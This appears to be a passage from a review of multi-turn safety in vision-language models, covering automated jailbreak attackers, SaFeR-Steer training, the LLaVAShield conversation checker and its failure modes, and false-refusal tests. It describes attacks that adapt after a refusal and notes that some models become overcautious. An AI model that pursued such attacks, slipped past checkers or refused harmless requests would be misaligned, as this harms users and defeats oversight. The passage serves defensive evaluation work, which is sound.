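MINT-Safe's user messages are fixed before training, whereas a real attacker can change approach after a refusal. Huang, Peng and colleagues had an automated attacker search through many possible conversations with GPT-4o, and it achieved 98% of its harmful goals. SafeMT's eight-turn scripts succeeded 51% of the time against the same model. The two tests used different goals, and the search had to succeed only once per goal, but fixed scripts probably still understate the risk.

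Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, therefore train on conversations that react to the model:

1. A model expands single-turn examples into user messages for whole conversations. Some conversations are harmless, some conceal a risk, and some are strong attacks.
2. One model adapts these messages to the conversation, and another writes careful replies. The team keeps a conversation if every reply is safe and the replies are helpful on average, then fine-tunes the student model on 12,934 of them.
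3. The student trains with GRPO on 2,000 further conversations. A tutor model scores each reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, then writes the next user message in response to it.

With r_t for a turn's combined score between 0 and 1, the reward for a conversation is

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The minimum keeps high scores on good replies from masking the low score of a dangerous one. Suppose four replies in one conversation score 0.9 and a fifth scores 0.1, while every reply in another scores 0.7. The averages are 0.74 and 0.70, so the first conversation would rank higher on the average alone. With λ at 0.5, the rewards are 0.42 and 0.70, and the second ranks higher.

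Good and bad replies in a conversation receive the same advantage value, as in MT-EditFlow. The tutor also writes different messages in each rollout, so some conversations may score lower only because of what the user asked, as can also happen with the chain loss.

On multi-turn tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 24.66 to 64.89 and its helpfulness score from 46.48 to 72.35. Each score is the percentage of conversations that reach a strict pass mark. For safety, a conversation must average at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3, and a correct refusal that lectures the user gets only 2, so a conversation can fail without being harmful. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply is easier to interpret, and it fell from 67.9% to 28.2%. Only 3.4% of conversations failed at the last turn, so most of the remaining failures come earlier.

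Some models trained on single turns did much worse in conversations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the single-turn method TIS passed 82.5% of single-turn safety tests but only 36.7% of multi-turn ones, though the pass marks differ. Single-turn safety training can still carry over to some extent. SaFeR-VLM, which Hu, Li and colleagues also class as a single-turn method, reached 55.2% on the multi-turn tests, compared with 50.3% for a model fine-tuned on SaFeR-Steer's conversations without the reinforcement learning stage.

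The 3-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 for safety when trained with the full SaFeR-Steer method and 24.5 without the second stage. Removing either the reactive user messages or the special reward lowered the score to 51.1. Good examples of safe conversations therefore contributed far more than the attacker's reactive messages.

On SafeMT, the same small model's attack success rate at eight turns fell from 33.5% to 20.8% after training. But longer conversations remain riskier, since the trained model's rate at two turns was 6.2%.

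### Checking the conversation from outside

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a second model check the conversation. LLaVAShield, a 7-billion-parameter checker, takes the whole conversation and a list of policies as input. It outputs separate verdicts on the user and the assistant, any policies they violated, and an explanation.

The MMDS dataset has 4,484 annotated dialogues. Automated attacks produced 756 unsafe dialogues, a public dataset supplied 2,000 safe ones, and the rest are altered copies. In some copies, safe replies replace the assistant's harmful ones, so the checker learns to accept a good refusal even when the user is malicious.

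On 330 test dialogues, LLaVAShield caught 92% of the unsafe users and 88% of the unsafe assistants, while GPT-5-mini caught 61% and 64%. LLaVAShield raised almost no false alarms. But most of the safe and unsafe dialogues come from different sources, so LLaVAShield may have partly learned to recognize the source. On VLGuard, an outside test, LLaVAShield flagged about 35% of safe inputs and GPT-5-mini about 2%, as calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

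An outside checker works with any model, including one whose weights the developer can't change, and it can apply new policies without retraining. In a test with 50 unsafe dialogues, Huang, Peng and colleagues removed the violated policies from the list. LLaVAShield then accepted all of them, while GPT-5-mini still flagged the user in 30% of the dialogues and the assistant in 34%. However, a checker adds computation at every turn, and it can only pass or block a reply, whereas a trained model can decline to locate the house and still discuss its architecture.

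Zhu, Dai and colleagues used a small model to predict the user's intent and add the relevant safety rules to the main model's prompt. Most models then gave fewer unsafe replies, but some, especially the Llama 3.2 models, became too cautious.

A developer can combine training with a checker. If a trained model gives an unsafe reply to 20% of attacks and the checker catches 88% of unsafe replies, 2.4% of attacks get through, assuming the two make mistakes independently. The true figure would be higher, because an attack that succeeds against one is more likely to succeed against the other.

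### False refusals

A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so a safety test also needs harmless requests. Zhu, Chen and colleagues used two sets of prompts that sound harmful but aren't. LLaVA-NeXT-7B originally refused 8.5% of one set and 17.0% of the other. TAD-Align lowered these rates to 7.5% and 12.8%, while SPA-VL raised them to 17.5% and 27.0%. A model can therefore become safer without refusing more harmless requests.

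But both sets contain only single prompts, so they can't show whether a model becomes overcautious as a conversation goes on. SaFeR-Steer's helpfulness score doesn't show this either, because its judge is told not to penalize correct refusals. A better test would use pairs of conversations that differ in one earlier message, such as the former partner and grandmother examples. A model would pass only if it refused in the first and answered in the second.

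### Tests of image output

All four studies test models that reply only in text. MINT-Safe and MMDS include conversations with several images, but the user supplies them. The results therefore can't show whether a model would produce a harmful picture through a series of edits that each look acceptable. State contamination is also a safety problem when models generate images, because a picture the model should have refused to make becomes the starting point for the next edit.

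Developers' published tests don't fill this gap. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes checks on the request, on uploaded images, on the two together, and on the finished picture. OpenAI tested these safeguards on a fixed set of prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The two versions of the model showed an unsafe image for 1.09% and 1.41% of the prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The card reports no test over several turns, although OpenAI advertises the model for long editing conversations. It also gives no rate of false refusals, because the test included no harmless prompts. OpenAI reviews conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse.

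OpenAI promised "more control over editing rounds" with Images 2.6, which has its own system card. The summary in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* mentions safety evaluations but not whether they cover several turns. OpenAI does run multi-turn tests for its main assistants, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on multi-turn attacks and vision. Among outside evaluations, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) includes the image generators Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, and treats image generation separately from language and vision-language tasks.

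A test of an assistant that returns images would need a simulated attacker that sees each picture before writing the next message. The judge would need all the messages, the original photo and every later picture, because comparing only consecutive pictures could miss a harmful change made in small steps. Each attack would also need to be paired with a harmless conversation that asks for equally large edits, so that a model couldn't pass by refusing to change photos.
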